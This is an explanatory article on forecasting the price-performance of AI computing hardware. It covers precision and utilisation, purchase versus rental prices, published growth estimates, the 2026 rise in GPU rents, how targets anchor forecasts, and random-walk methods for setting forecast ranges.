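# Forecasting the price of AI computing hardware, and how published targets affect the forecasts

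## What is being forecast, and what kinds of number are published about it?

Forecasting the price of AI computing hardware means estimating what the chips that train and run AI systems will cost in future years, relative to how much arithmetic they can do. Most of these chips are graphics processing units (GPUs), which engineers first designed to draw images but which also suit the repetitive calculations in neural networks. The American company NVIDIA received most of the spending on AI chips from 2023 to 2025, according to Epoch AI, a research group that keeps data on AI hardware. Google and Amazon design chips mainly for their own data centres.

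Anyone who makes such a forecast today sees other people's numbers. Chipmakers publish roadmaps, companies announce cost goals, researchers keep tables of past prices, and trade publications print current rental prices. Any of these can become an anchor, a number that a forecaster sees before making an estimate and that pulls the estimate towards it. This pull is sometimes justified, because some of these numbers contain real information about the future.

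The price matters because it is an input to models of when very capable AI will become affordable to train, such as the one the researcher Ajeya Cotra published in 2020. *GATE* (2025), Epoch AI's model of how automation by AI would affect the economy, sets the cost of a unit of computing capacity at 1/(H × S), where H is how much computation a dollar of hardware buys per year and S is the useful work that software gets out of each operation. If a forecast of H is double the true value, every future training run looks half as expensive as it will be.

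### Operations, speed and precision

The basic unit is the FLOP, or floating-point operation, which is one addition, multiplication or similar step on numbers with a decimal point. Article 3 of the EU's AI Act defines the term to cover any mathematical operation or assignment involving such numbers. FLOP is a count of operations, while FLOP/s is the number performed per second. A chip that runs at 1e15 FLOP/s (a one followed by fifteen zeros) performs 3.6e18 FLOP in an hour. The two units are easy to mix up. For example, a footnote in *GATE* expands FLOP as operations "per second", while the surrounding text uses it for a total.

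A chip's speed depends on its number precision, which is how many bits (binary digits) it uses for each number. With fewer bits, the numbers are coarser, but the chip can handle more of them at once, and neural networks tolerate the coarseness well. For the H100, which much of the field uses as a reference chip, NVIDIA lists 34 trillion FLOP/s at 64 bits, 67 trillion at 32 bits, 1,979 trillion at 16 bits and 3,958 trillion at 8 bits. The 16-bit and 8-bit figures are marked with an asterisk. The University of Tübingen's *H100* page explains that the asterisk means "with sparsity", a mode in which the chip skips zeros that sit in a regular pattern, and that the values are half as large without it. The usual round figure of 1e15 FLOP/s comes from the 16-bit value without sparsity, which is about 990 trillion.

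Price-performance is computing performance per dollar of purchase price, usually measured in FLOP/s per dollar. It means little without a stated precision, because a chip's speed depends on the bit width of the numbers it processes. Our World in Data's *GPU computational performance per dollar* uses 32-bit speeds, which give an H100 at $26,000 about 2.6e9 FLOP/s per dollar. The same chip at the same price offers about 3.8e10 at 16 bits, some fifteen times as much. Epoch AI avoids this problem by multiplying a chip's peak operations per second by the bit width. An H100 does twice as many operations per second at 8 bits as at 16, so its score is the same at both.

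### Peak speed and achieved speed

All of these are peak speeds, which a chip could reach only if it never had to wait. In practice it waits for data to arrive from memory or from other chips, and long training runs break off and restart. Engineers express the shortfall as model FLOPs utilisation (MFU), which *Evaluating MFU as a Proxy for GPU Power for Energy-Aware Simulation* (2026) defines as

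MFU = (tokens per second × FLOP required per token) / peak FLOP/s

where a token is a word or a piece of one. When memory sets the pace instead of arithmetic, a chip may look fully busy to monitoring software while its MFU drops.

The gap between advertised and achieved speed is large. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) reports 21% of peak in steady training on NVIDIA's B300 chips after a round of optimisation, and 18% when the slow warm-up after each restart is included. How close a chip can get to its advertised peak also varies from chip to chip. *LLMQ* (2025), a paper about training models on cheaper hardware, tests chips on one very large matrix multiplication, which suits a GPU about as well as any task can. NVIDIA's L40S reached 270 of its advertised 362 trillion FLOP/s, or about 75%, while two consumer chips slightly exceeded their advertised peaks, at 103% and 108%.

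The gap between peak and actual performance has little effect on a forecast of the trend if utilisation stays roughly constant, because a constant factor drops out of a growth rate. But if arithmetic speeds up faster than memory and the links between chips, peak price-performance would overstate the real improvement. This concern is greatest for inference, the running of finished models. For this reason, Jason Li's *Inference Performance Index*, which Epoch AI published in November 2026, compares hardware on memory and inter-chip communication rather than on FLOP/s alone.

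### One chip, two prices

Epoch AI estimates the purchase price of an H100 at $30,000 in 2023, $28,000 in 2024 and $26,000 in 2025. Most AI chips have no single list price, so the estimates are based on reported deals, order values and executives' statements. They cover the chip module but not the server.

Spreading a chip's purchase price over the hours it will work gives its amortised cost, which can be compared with an hourly rent. Four years contain about 35,060 hours, so an H100 that cost $26,000 and works for four years comes to $0.74 an hour for the chip alone. Running at 1e15 FLOP/s throughout, it would perform about 1.26e23 FLOP, or 4.9e18 peak FLOP per dollar.

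Most users instead rent chips and pay a GPU-hour price, which is the rent for one chip for one hour. EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026) gives two readings for mid-October 2026. An index of completed rentals at "neoclouds", cloud companies that specialise in AI chips, was $2.74, and the median of 36 advertised rates was $3.53. At $2.74 an hour, a dollar buys 1.3e18 peak FLOP, so the price per FLOP differs almost fourfold between buying and renting the same chip.

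| H100 price | Dollars per hour | Peak FLOP per dollar | FLOP per dollar at 15–35% utilisation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Purchase, over four years, chip only | 0.74 | 4.9e18 | 7.3e17 to 1.7e18 |
| Rent, completed deals | 2.74 | 1.3e18 | 2.0e17 to 4.6e17 |
| Rent, advertised rates | 3.53 | 1.0e18 | 1.5e17 to 3.6e17 |

The utilisation range in the last column is one that Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, assumed for pre-training, the main phase in which a model learns from data. They turned the size of a training run into dollars with this formula:

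cost = FLOP / (peak FLOP/s × MFU × 3,600) × GPU-hour price

For a run of 1e25 FLOP on H100s at $2.74 an hour, the formula gives about $51 million at 15% utilisation and $22 million at 35%. Uncertainty about how well engineers use the chips can therefore change a cost estimate more than a year of improvement in the chips would.

The gap between purchase price and rent exists partly because rent covers more than the chips. *GATE* lists what else a large installation needs: cooling, power delivery, fast links between chips, electricity, maintenance and staff. The rent has to cover all of these, as well as idle hours, the cost of capital and a profit. Index publishers therefore have to state what their rental price includes. Shanghai Metals Market's *Launch of the SMM Computing Power Rental Composite Price Index* (2026) specifies a whole server with eight H100s, the chips' own electricity and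 Chinese value-added tax. The rest of the gap reflects scarcity, because when chips are short, rents follow demand, whatever the owner paid for the hardware years earlier.

The $0.74 is also a rough estimate, because it assumes that the chip runs continuously for four years and is then worth nothing. A three-year life would make it $0.99 an hour, and a five-year life $0.59. Rents change within weeks. EconoTimes' *B200 Implied GPU Rental Price Rises 4.7% as B300 Falls 5.7%* (2026) puts the H100's implied rent at $2.95 on 28 November. In 2026 rents rose sharply while the purchase price of a given amount of performance kept falling, so a forecast that "compute will get cheaper" could be right about one price and wrong about the other.

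### Dollars of which year, and how fast

Comparing chip prices in each year's own dollars hides part of their fall, because a dollar bought less of most things in 2025 than in 2023. Epoch AI finds that the price-performance of newly bought chips grew by 49% a year from 2023 to 2025 after adjusting for inflation, and by 45% a year without the adjustment. Over a decade, that four-point gap compounds to a difference of about 30% in the forecast.

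The usual correction for inflation uses the US consumer price index, which tracks the cost of what households buy and has little to do with data centres. Our World in Data uses it because there is no comprehensive index of AI goods, and argues that it at least captures opportunity cost, meaning what else the money could have bought.

Forecasters state speed of improvement either as a growth rate or as a doubling time, the years it takes for price-performance to double. For a yearly growth rate g,

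doubling time = ln 2 / ln(1 + g)

With g = 0.49, the doubling time is 0.693 / 0.399, or 1.7 years. Epoch AI's 90% confidence interval for the growth rate, 36% to 66%, corresponds to doubling times of 2.3 to 1.4 years. When performance per dollar rises 49% a year, the price of a fixed amount of performance falls to 1/1.49 of its former level each year. That is a drop of 33%, not 49% as is often assumed, and the price halves in the same 1.7 years.

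### Four kinds of published number

A forecaster looking for guidance will find measured values, forecasts, targets and market prices. Any of these can anchor the forecast. They often look alike (a dollar figure with a year beside it), but they are evidence of different things.

A measured reference value is a past or current figure, such as the $26,000 price of an H100 in 2025 or a point on the Our World in Data curve. It shows where a trend starts and, if there are enough points, how steep it has been. Most errors come from confusing definitions. For example, someone who sees the 32-bit figure for an H100 before estimating 16-bit performance per dollar starts from a number fifteen times too low.

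A forecast is an estimate of what will happen. For example, an analyst who projects the 49% growth rate forward from 2025 would forecast that the performance that cost $26,000 that year will cost about $3,500 in 2030, in 2025 dollars. This projection combines the reference values with a judgement that the trend will hold. It contains no new observations, so ten analysts who extend the same trend provide much closer to one piece of evidence than to ten.

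A target is a number that an organization says it aims to reach. If a chipmaker announces a goal of $2,000 for that same performance in 2030, outsiders learn something about its engineering plans, and the firm, unlike an analyst, has some power to bring the result about. But the firm may also have chosen the number to impress investors or unsettle a rival, and a public agency may set a goal it expects to miss because it wants people to try harder. So a target mixes knowledge, intention and persuasion, usually with no indication of how much of each, and it rarely comes with a probability.

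A market price is one that buyers and sellers agreed to with their own money at stake. The $2.74 figure for completed H100 rentals reflects what many people know about supply and demand, but only for October 2026. It reflects expectations about 2030 weakly, if at all. The median advertised rate of $3.53 is weaker evidence because a seller can post a rate that nobody pays.

### Three things a number can do to forecasts

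In an invented example, five forecasters estimate the 2030 price of the computing performance that cost $26,000 in 2025. Their central estimates are $2,000, $3,000, $4,000, $6,000 and $8,000, and each forecaster's 90% range runs from a quarter of the central estimate to four times it. A company then publishes a target of $3,000.

The target might move the centre of the forecasts. If all five forecasters cut their estimates by a quarter, the middle estimate falls from $4,000 to $3,000, but the highest is still four times the lowest and everyone is as unsure as before. Or the target might reduce dispersion, the spread of central estimates across forecasters. The five estimates could change to $3,000, $3,500, $4,000, $4,500 and $5,000, with the middle one unchanged. Or the target might narrow each forecaster's range, so that it runs from half to double the central estimate instead of from a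 quarter to four times, while the central estimates stay the same. Real forecasters may well make all three changes at once, and a study that measures only one can miss the others.

A shift of the centre is a bias only if it moves the group away from the eventual price, so nobody can identify a bias from the shift alone. Lower dispersion shows closer agreement, which a reader may mistake for greater knowledge. If the five forecasters converged because they all read the same press release, their errors now point the same way, and averaging their estimates no longer cancels much of the error. The test of the ranges is calibration, the match between stated probabilities and outcomes. Ranges stated at 90% should contain the actual price 90% of the time. If the forecasters' original ranges met that standard and the target held no real information, the narrower ranges will miss the actual price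 more than 10% of the time.

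## How fast has AI computing become cheaper?

The most current measurement is the one from Epoch AI, which puts the growth in price-performance at 49% a year from 2023 to 2025. It is an average over what customers bought, not over what chipmakers offered. For each quarter, Epoch AI adds up the performance of all the AI chips sold and divides the total by what buyers paid for them:

performance per dollar = Σ (performance of chip i × units of i sold) / Σ (price of chip i × units of i sold)

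The calculation covers 24 chip models and adjusts their performance for bit width. It weights each model by its share of the quarter's spending, so a bargain that hardly anyone buys has almost no effect on the result.

On this measure, a dollar bought about 5.6e11 bit-operations per second in early 2023 and 1.4e12 at the end of 2025, in 2025 dollars. Performance per dollar grew 6% a year until mid-2024, then roughly doubled each year.

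The jump came from a change of chip generation. On a scale where an H100 at its 2025 price scores 1, an H100 in late 2024 scored 0.90. In the third quarter of 2024, about 71% of spending went to the H100 and its close relative the H200, and the average score for all chips was just above 1. A year later, 72% went to NVIDIA's newer Blackwell chips, the GB200 and GB300, which scored 1.75 and 2.32, and the average rose to nearly 2.3. The H100's score rose only from 0.80 to 1.00 in three years, through modest price cuts and inflation.

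Because the twelve quarters include only one such changeover, the growth rate depends a good deal on how it is calculated. Epoch AI got 49% a year by fitting a trend through all the quarters. Using only the first and last quarters gives about 40%, which is still inside the 90% interval of 36% to 66%. A longer comparison gives some support to the 49% estimate, although it rests on just two chips. After inflation, the GB300 costs about 5.5 times as much as NVIDIA's P100 did in 2016 and performs about 200 times as well. It therefore offers about 37 times as much performance per dollar, which is also growth of 49% a year over nine years.

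Google's and Amazon's chips look much cheaper than NVIDIA's in these data. Google's TPU v6e scores 5.9 and Amazon's Trainium2 scores 4.4, against 2.3 for the best NVIDIA chip. Much of the gap comes from using different kinds of prices. Google and Amazon did not sell these chips directly in this period, so Epoch AI uses an estimate of what they pay their manufacturing partners. For NVIDIA, it uses the prices outside customers pay, which include NVIDIA's high margin. Epoch AI warns that this makes the Google and Amazon chips look better than they would to an outside buyer, who would have to pay a margin on them too.

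The distortion is small so far. These two chips accounted for about 5% of spending in the last quarter of 2025, and leaving them out lowers the average for that quarter by about 6%. But the distortion would grow if Google shifted more of its spending to its own chips, because the average would rise even if nobody else could buy computing more cheaply.

### NVIDIA's data-centre chips since 2007

In *How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?*, Del Sozzo, Fleming and colleagues at MIT (2026) collected data on 102 GPUs that NVIDIA released for data centres between 2007 and 2025. They fitted an exponential curve, Y = αe^(βt), to each GPU characteristic, where Y is the characteristic's value, t is the year and e^β − 1 is the yearly growth rate. They gave every GPU model equal weight, regardless of how many units NVIDIA sold.

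Peak performance at 16 bits grew by 62% a year, while the release price grew by 15%, so performance per dollar grew by about 41% a year (1.62 / 1.15 ≈ 1.41). At 32 bits, performance per dollar grew by 31% a year. Del Sozzo and colleagues also looked at the best-performing chip of each year. These chips' 16-bit performance grew faster, by 69% a year, but their prices rose by 23% a year, so their performance per dollar grew two or three percentage points more slowly than for the whole range.

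These figures are not adjusted for inflation, so the comparable Epoch AI figure is its unadjusted 45%. The gap between 41% and 45% is small given the uncertainty in both. Missing list prices also weaken both estimates. Del Sozzo and colleagues dropped about a third of their GPUs from the per-dollar analysis because they could not find a price.

Some of the progress since 2007 came from changes that chip designers can't repeat. NVIDIA first added circuits for 16-bit arithmetic to its chips in 2016. In 2017 it added Tensor Cores, which do only the matrix multiplications that neural networks need. Together these changes raised 16-bit performance roughly tenfold. Spread over 18 years, a tenfold gain equals about 14% a year.

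Memory has improved much more slowly. Memory capacity per dollar grew by 9% a year, and memory bandwidth (how fast a chip can move data in and out of memory) per dollar grew by 8%. At 8% a year, doubling takes about nine years. For users whose work is limited mainly by memory, as much inference is, prices have therefore fallen far less than the headline rates suggest.

The same data suggest a possible problem with Epoch AI's bit-width adjustment, which works only if speed doubles when the bit width halves. Del Sozzo and colleagues report that NVIDIA's B300 is about 3.1 times as fast at 4 bits as at 8, so its adjusted score is about 56% higher at 4 bits than at 8. The closely related GB300 accounted for more than half of all spending in the last quarter of 2025. If the Epoch AI series uses the GB300's 4-bit score, part of the recent jump comes from NVIDIA's decision to favour 4-bit arithmetic,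 which helps only users whose models still work well at such low precision.

### Older estimates

Estimates from a few years ago were much lower. AI Impacts, a research group that studies the future of AI, checked whether computing power per dollar was still growing tenfold about every four years, as it had over the previous quarter of a century. Its *2017 trend in the cost of computing* (2017) found that the figure for the cheapest GPUs was growing tenfold every 10 to 16 years, or 15% to 26% a year, based on launch prices and advertised 32-bit speeds. A second dataset, which used benchmark scores instead of advertised speeds, showed tenfold growth in 12 years.

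The group's follow-up, AI Impacts' *2019 recent trends in GPU price per FLOPS* (2020), is often cited for a price fall of 17% a year, which describes the cheapest GPUs at their release prices, again at 32 bits. AI Impacts preferred its estimate that the price of 32-bit performance fell by 13% a year, or tenfold in 17 years, based on about 38,000 prices at which shops and resellers offered GPUs between 2011 and 2020. The price of 16-bit fused multiply-add operations, which Tensor Cores perform and which matter most for AI, fell by about 40% a year, more than twice as fast as the commonly cited 17%.

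The events of 2026 had a precedent in 2017, when GPU prices rose. AI Impacts attributed the rise to demand from cryptocurrency miners. The 32-bit trend was about the same with or without the years affected.

In 2022, Epoch AI combined two existing datasets into a list of 470 GPUs released between 2006 and 2021. Their 32-bit performance per dollar doubled every 2.46 years, with a 95% interval of 2.24 to 2.72 years. For the 26 GPUs on the list that researchers had used in well-known machine learning work, the doubling time was 2.07 years. For the GPUs with the best performance per dollar in a given month, it was 2.95 years. Epoch AI calls these "top" GPUs, whereas Del Sozzo and colleagues use "top" for GPUs with the highest performance regardless of price.

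Epoch AI was wary of the 2.07-year figure because laboratories had been spending more on better GPUs over time, so the trend could partly reflect a change in what they bought. With 26 chips, the interval ran from 1.54 to 3.13 years, and the difference from the full list was not statistically significant. The same caution applies to the 2026 series, which by design combines improvements in chips with changes in buying habits. For example, the H20, a weaker chip that NVIDIA designed to comply with American export limits, scores only 0.32. Its share of spending fell from about a tenth in early 2025 to almost none by the autumn, which raised the average even without better chips.

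### Why the estimates differ

The table shows all of these results converted to growth in performance per dollar. It also includes two estimates from *To Store or To Regenerate?* (Zheng, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a paper on whether it is cheaper to store AI-generated images or regenerate them on request.

| Source | Chips | Precision | Price | Period | Growth per year | Doubling time (years) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
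| AI Impacts, 2017 | Cheapest GPUs | 32-bit | Launch | About 2007–2017 | 15–26% | 3.0–4.8 |
| AI Impacts, 2020 | Cheapest GPUs | 32-bit | Launch, inflation-adjusted | 2007–2020 | 20% | 3.8 |
| AI Impacts, 2020 | Cheapest GPUs on sale | 32-bit | Shops and resellers, inflation-adjusted | 2011–2020 | 15% | 5.1 |
| AI Impacts, 2020 | Cheapest GPUs on sale | 16-bit multiply-add | Shops and resellers, inflation-adjusted | 2015–2020 | 67% | 1.4 |
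| Epoch AI, 2022 | 470 GPUs | 32-bit | One price per model | 2006–2021 | 33% | 2.5 |
| Epoch AI, 2022 | 26 GPUs from machine learning | 32-bit | One price per model | 2006–2021 | 40% | 2.1 |
| Epoch AI, 2022 | Best value each month | 32-bit | One price per model | 2006–2021 | 26% | 3.0 |
| Del Sozzo and colleagues, 2026 | NVIDIA data-centre GPUs | 32-bit | Release, no inflation adjustment | 2007–2025 | 31% | 2.5 |
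| Del Sozzo and colleagues, 2026 | NVIDIA data-centre GPUs | 16-bit | Release, no inflation adjustment | 2007–2025 | 41% | 2.0 |
| Zheng and colleagues, 2026 | Data-centre GPUs | 16-bit | One price per model | 2016–2024 | 43% | 1.9 |
| Zheng and colleagues, 2026 | Data-centre GPUs | Lowest each chip supports | One price per model | 2016–2024 | 69% | 1.3 |
| Epoch AI, 2026 | 24 AI chips, weighted by spending | Adjusted for bit width | Purchase, inflation-adjusted | 2023–2025 | 49% | 1.7 |

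Precision affects the estimates most. AI Impacts got 15% and 67% from the same set of shop prices, depending on the type of operation. The range in the MIT data is similarly wide. For GPUs with few 64-bit units, 64-bit performance per dollar grew by 5% a year, while 16-bit performance with sparsity grew by 50%. Chipmakers have been giving more of each chip to the arithmetic that AI uses and less to other kinds, so the trend at any one precision reflects this shift as well as technical progress.

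The fastest rates come from letting precision fall over time. Zheng and colleagues get 69% a year by rating each chip at the lowest precision it supports, which is 16 bits for older chips and 4 bits for the newest. Del Sozzo and colleagues object to this kind of comparison. Bit widths can't keep shrinking for long, so a trend that depends on this is a poor guide to the future. In their model, Zheng and colleagues use the slower 16-bit rate of 30% a year, which may still be a little high. Their price per trillion FLOP/s falls from $92 for the V100, released in 2017, to $16 for the B200, released in 2024. That is a fall of only 22% a year, so other chips in the data must have a large effect on the fitted rate.

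At the same precision, the choice of chips has little effect on the measured growth rate. Epoch AI's 470 GPUs include many gaming cards, and Del Sozzo and colleagues cover only data-centre models, but at 32 bits the two growth rates are 33% and 31%. The type of price matters somewhat more. AI Impacts found growth of 20% with launch prices and 15% with shop prices, and different start dates explained only part of the gap.

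The rows for data-centre chips, at 16 bits or with a bit-width adjustment, are the relevant ones for what AI developers have been getting for their money. They range from 41% to 49% a year. The low figures from 2017 and 2020 were reasonable estimates of something else, so comparing them with the 49% exaggerates how much progress has sped up. Progress has probably still sped up somewhat. In 2022, Epoch AI thought a doubling time below two years was implausible for GPUs in general, and its estimate for recent AI chips is 1.7 years.

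### Rents in 2026

Renting chips became more expensive during the same months that buyers were moving to better ones. SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage* (2026) put the price of an H100 on a one-year contract at $1.70 per GPU-hour in October 2025 and $2.35 in March 2026. Before late 2025, most people in the industry had expected H100 rents to drop as Blackwell chips arrived. SemiAnalysis, a chip research firm, compiles this price index from a monthly survey of more than 100 cloud companies, buyers and sellers, and checks it against actual deals. It also sells its data to investors and arranges some rentals, so it has a commercial interest in an active market.

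Prices rose faster for newer chips. The investor Tunguz reported that the B200, a Blackwell chip, rose from $2.31 an hour in early March to $4.95 in late April on the Ornn Compute Price Index, which tracks short-term rentals. His figures for the gap between the B200 and the H200 imply that the H200 rose from $2.03 to $3.15. TMTPost's *GPU租赁最高涨21%，云计算服务提供商Nebius盘前涨超9%* reported in September 2026 that the cloud company Nebius raised its list prices for on-demand rental in the autumn.

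| Chip | Measure | Earlier price per hour | Later price per hour | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| H100 | SemiAnalysis, one-year contract | $1.70 (October 2025) | $2.35 (March 2026) | +38% |
| H200 | Ornn index, from Tunguz | $2.03 (early March 2026) | $3.15 (late April 2026) | +55% |
| B200 | Ornn index, from Tunguz | $2.31 (early March 2026) | $4.95 (late April 2026) | +114% |
| H100 | Nebius list price, from TMTPost | $3.85 (September 2026) | $4.50 (October 2026) | +17% |
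| H200 | Nebius list price, from TMTPost | $4.50 (September 2026) | $5.40 (October 2026) | +20% |
| B200 | Nebius list price, from TMTPost | $7.15 (September 2026) | $8.50 (October 2026) | +19% |
| B300 | Nebius list price, from TMTPost | $7.85 (September 2026) | $9.50 (October 2026) | +21% |

These measures cover different kinds of deal, so they should not be joined into one series. The list prices also lag. According to SemiAnalysis, cloud companies usually hold their on-demand price fixed for long periods, let the share of rented chips vary, and change the price only when nearly all or too few of their chips are rented. The increase at Nebius in October therefore probably reflects a shortage that had been building for months.

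The rise in the rental price from $1.70 to $2.35 cut the computation that a dollar buys on an H100 by 28% in five months. For users who rent, that undid about ten months of hardware progress at 49% a year.

By late November, the B200 was no longer clearly cheaper to rent per operation than the older H100. EconoTimes gives implied rents for 28 November of $9.52 for the B200, $10.85 for the B300 and $6.88 for the H200, without naming the index behind them. The B200 then cost 3.2 times as much per hour as the H100 for about 2.3 times the peak 16-bit speed, so the H100 was cheaper per operation. At Nebius's list prices, the B200 cost only 1.9 times as much and was the cheaper chip per operation. The EconoTimes figures need some caution because they put the H200 at more than twice the rent of the H100, which has the same processor and less memory, while Nebius charges only 20% more for the H200.

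### Why rents rose while chips improved

The B200 gave buyers nearly 50% more performance per dollar than the H100. Zheng and colleagues price the B200 at $40,000, about 1.5 times the H100's $26,000 in 2025, for 2.3 times the speed. Over four years of continuous use, $40,000 comes to $1.14 an hour, while the rents above were between two and eight times as high. A better chip lowers the cost of adding computing capacity, but it brings rents down only if enough of these chips reach data centres to meet demand.

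GPU rental prices did not fall in early 2026. SemiAnalysis found that on-demand capacity was sold out for every type of GPU, and that customers had already booked all the capacity due to come online until August or September. When it looked for 64 H100s or H200s, a small order, half of the providers it asked had none. Some customers renewed H100 contracts at the rate they had agreed two or three years earlier, when the chip was new. SemiAnalysis names image and video generation as one source of demand, but gives more weight to AI agents, which carry out long, multi-step tasks and use far more computation than chatbots. It also argues that users who get back five or ten times what they spend on AI tools will accept large price increases before they use less.

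The speed of the increase also points to scarcity. The B200's rental price more than doubled in about six weeks on a single index, and the cost of owning chips already installed can't have changed nearly that much. Tunguz links the jumps to new AI model releases, and notes that every major release since September 2025 came before or during a rise in the B200's price. However, releases are so frequent that almost any price jump will have one nearby, which weakens this evidence.

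Memory costs played a part, mostly by holding back new supply. The newsletter *Charts of the Week* reports that monthly contract prices for DRAM, the standard working memory in computers, had more than tripled by March 2026, and links this to a rise of about 25% in producer prices for computers. According to SemiAnalysis, server makers worried about their margins then raised the prices of AI servers by much more than the extra cost of components. It says some cloud companies expected too little profit from new installations at those prices and delayed or cancelled them, which left fewer chips to rent.

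This also affects purchase prices. The Epoch AI series stops at the end of 2025 and covers only the chip, not the rest of the server. Anyone who bought complete servers in 2026 probably saw a smaller improvement than 49%, but how much smaller is still unclear.

The evidence on margins is more mixed. Rising rents raised the profits of companies that already owned chips, since their hardware costs were fixed. SemiAnalysis notes that those with short contracts gained first because they could reprice sooner. It also describes a feedback loop in which cloud companies that expect higher prices buy hardware early and make the shortage worse. NVIDIA's margin helps explain why its chips cost more per unit of performance than Google's, but it was already high before 2026, so it does not explain the sudden rise in rents.

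In late November there were signs that the rise in rents was ending. The Information's *Nvidia Chip Demand Tested by Unsold Servers, Falling Rental Rates* described a sudden surplus that had built up over a few weeks. The EconoTimes figures only partly fit this. In the week to 28 November, the B300's rent fell by 5.7%, possibly because renters expected more of these chips to arrive soon, but rents for the B200, H100 and H200 were still rising.

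## How is a past trend turned into a forecast, and how wide should the range be?

The simplest forecast of price-performance extends its past growth as a straight line on a logarithmic scale. Improvement compounds, so the logarithm rises by roughly the same amount every year. Epoch AI measured growth of 49% a year, which adds ln 1.49, or about 0.40, to the natural logarithm each year. Five more years at that rate would add 2.0, and a dollar would then buy e^2.0, or about 7.4, times as much performance.

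Estimating how wrong that figure could be is harder, because a price series only a few years long is too short to test a five-year forecast. Farmer and Lafond (2015), in *How predictable is technological progress?*, got around this by pooling forecasts for many technologies.

### A random walk with drift

Farmer and Lafond describe the cost of a technology with one equation:

log cost this year = log cost last year + μ + shock

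Here μ is the drift, or average yearly change, and the shock is a random number with mean zero and standard deviation K. The drift is negative for a falling cost and has the same size but the opposite sign for performance per dollar.

Most earlier work instead fitted a straight line through all the data and treated each year's distance from the line as noise. If chips turn out 20% cheaper than the line in one year, the fitted line implies that prices will return to it, while the random walk continues the trend from the new, lower price. Shocks therefore accumulate in the random walk, and the uncertainty grows with the horizon even if the forecaster knows the drift exactly. The random walk also gave more accurate forecasts on average, especially over short horizons.

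Farmer and Lafond tested the model by hindcasting, which means forecasting from a past date using only the data up to then and comparing the forecast with what happened. They started with 66 technologies, from transistors and solar panels to beer and industrial chemicals, and kept the 53 whose costs had clearly fallen. Each forecast used six years of data and extended up to 20 years ahead, which gave 6,391 forecasts. They divided each error by the technology's own K to put steady and volatile technologies on the same scale. These scaled errors grew with the horizon at about the rate expected from the theory, but they were larger than its simplest version allows. The errors kept shrinking as the data window grew to 16 yearly changes, the longest window they report in detail.

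This test is somewhat too favorable to the forecasting method because Farmer and Lafond chose the 53 technologies by looking at the whole record, which a forecaster at the time could not have done. One of the technologies they dropped was nuclear power, whose cost rose. The results are therefore more informative about trends that vary in speed than about trends that stop. Even among the 53, progress tended to be slightly slower than forecast when the forecast looked more than about 11 years ahead.

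### How the error grows

Suppose a forecaster has m past yearly changes and wants to look t years ahead. The estimated drift, μ̂, is the average of the m changes. All the intermediate values cancel out of this average, so it depends only on the first and last data points. The forecast is the latest log cost plus t × μ̂, and its error is

error = t × (μ − μ̂) + the sum of the next t shocks

Each future shock has variance K², so the sum of t independent shocks has variance K²t. The estimated drift is an average of m changes, so its variance is K²/m. The error formula multiplies the drift error by t, which multiplies its variance by t², giving K²t²/m. Past and future shocks are independent of each other, so the two variances add up:

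variance of the error = K²(t + t²/m)

The first term would remain however long the record was. The second comes from not knowing the drift, and it becomes larger than the first once the forecast covers a longer period than the record. Since the forecaster must also estimate K from the same m changes, the errors follow a Student t distribution with m − 1 degrees of freedom, which has fatter tails than the normal distribution.

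For example, with a drift of 0.40 a year, K = 0.20, ten past changes and a five-year horizon, the central forecast is the 7.4-fold gain given above. The variance is 0.04 × (5 + 2.5) = 0.30, so the standard deviation is 0.55. With nine degrees of freedom, a 90% range extends 1.83 standard deviations, or 1.0, either way. The log gain is therefore between 1.0 and 3.0, so a dollar would buy between 2.7 and 20 times as much computing.

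A five-year forecast should have a wider range than the one produced by compounding the ends of Epoch AI's 90% interval for the growth rate. Compounding 36% and 66% for five years gives 4.7 to 12.6 times the starting value. But the interval covers only uncertainty about the average growth rate from 2023 to 2025, so this calculation assumes that growth will then continue at one constant rate, with no new shocks.

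### Shocks that come in runs

The simple formula is itself too narrow. In the hindcasts, the average squared error was about twice what it predicts. Farmer and Lafond explain this by autocorrelation: a year of unusually fast progress tends to come before another one. They let part of each year's shock carry over into the next:

shock = v(this year) + θ × v(last year)

where the v's are independent and θ sets how much carries over. The factor t + t²/m in the variance then becomes A*/(1 + θ²), with

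A* = −2θ + (1 + 2(m − 1)θ/m + θ²) × (t + t²/m)

A value of θ = 0.63 matched the actual errors best. In the example, using it raises the factor from 7.5 to 12.7 and widens the range to between 2.0 and 27 times. The correction is an approximation that works best with more than about 15 past changes. The value of 0.63 is a bit suspicious, because the average θ estimated from the individual technologies is only about 0.25. The higher value may be compensating for other flaws in the model. This matters little for setting a range, because 0.63 reproduces the size of past errors.

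The choice of K matters more, and 0.20 is probably too low for chips. Farmer and Lafond estimate K at 0.24 for transistors, 0.32 for hard disks and 0.38 for DRAM. Technologies that improve faster also have larger shocks, and their fitted line for this gives a K of about 0.32 at a drift of 0.40.

| Method | 90% range for the gain over five years |
|---|---|
| Compounding 36% and 66% a year | 4.7 to 12.6 times |
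| Random walk, K = 0.20 | 2.7 to 20 times |
| Random walk, K = 0.20, with autocorrelation | 2.0 to 27 times |
| Random walk, K = 0.32 | 1.5 to 37 times |
| Random walk, K = 0.32, with autocorrelation | 0.9 to 60 times |

The last row includes a small chance that computing gets more expensive. Past forecast errors across many technologies imply that chance for a technology this volatile, though it seems too pessimistic for AI chips.

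Forecasters have to take K from other technologies because the AI chip series is too short. In Epoch AI's data, the performance per dollar of purchased chips rose 23% from 2023 to 2024 and 91% from 2024 to 2025. These two changes give an estimated K of 0.31. But with only two changes, the Student distribution has one degree of freedom, and the five-year range would run from about 1/3,700 of the central forecast to about 3,700 times it.

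### Progress in jumps

The model draws its shocks from a bell curve, while electronic components tend to improve in jumps. In *Punctuated Equilibrium in Technological Capabilities*, M'Hamdi and Jeong (2026) studied about 1.74 million product records from two electronics distributors. For each specification, such as memory speed, they tracked the level that only the best 1% of products reached, and counted a rise of more than 26% as a substantial advance. Among 29 specifications they examined closely, 78% of the runs of substantial advances lasted just one year. In three-year windows that began with an advance, the first year brought 79% of the total gain on average. The 79% figure is high partly because every window starts with a jump. Both figures measure performance, so they are not direct evidence about price.

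Jumps affect a five-year forecast less than a one-year forecast, because several of them average out. When Farmer and Lafond simulated shocks with heavier tails, errors increased mainly at short horizons. Fitting a trend to only part of a product cycle is a greater danger. Performance per dollar grew 6% a year up to mid-2024, according to Epoch AI, and then doubled every year. Over five years, the first rate would raise performance per dollar by about a third, and the second would multiply it by 32.

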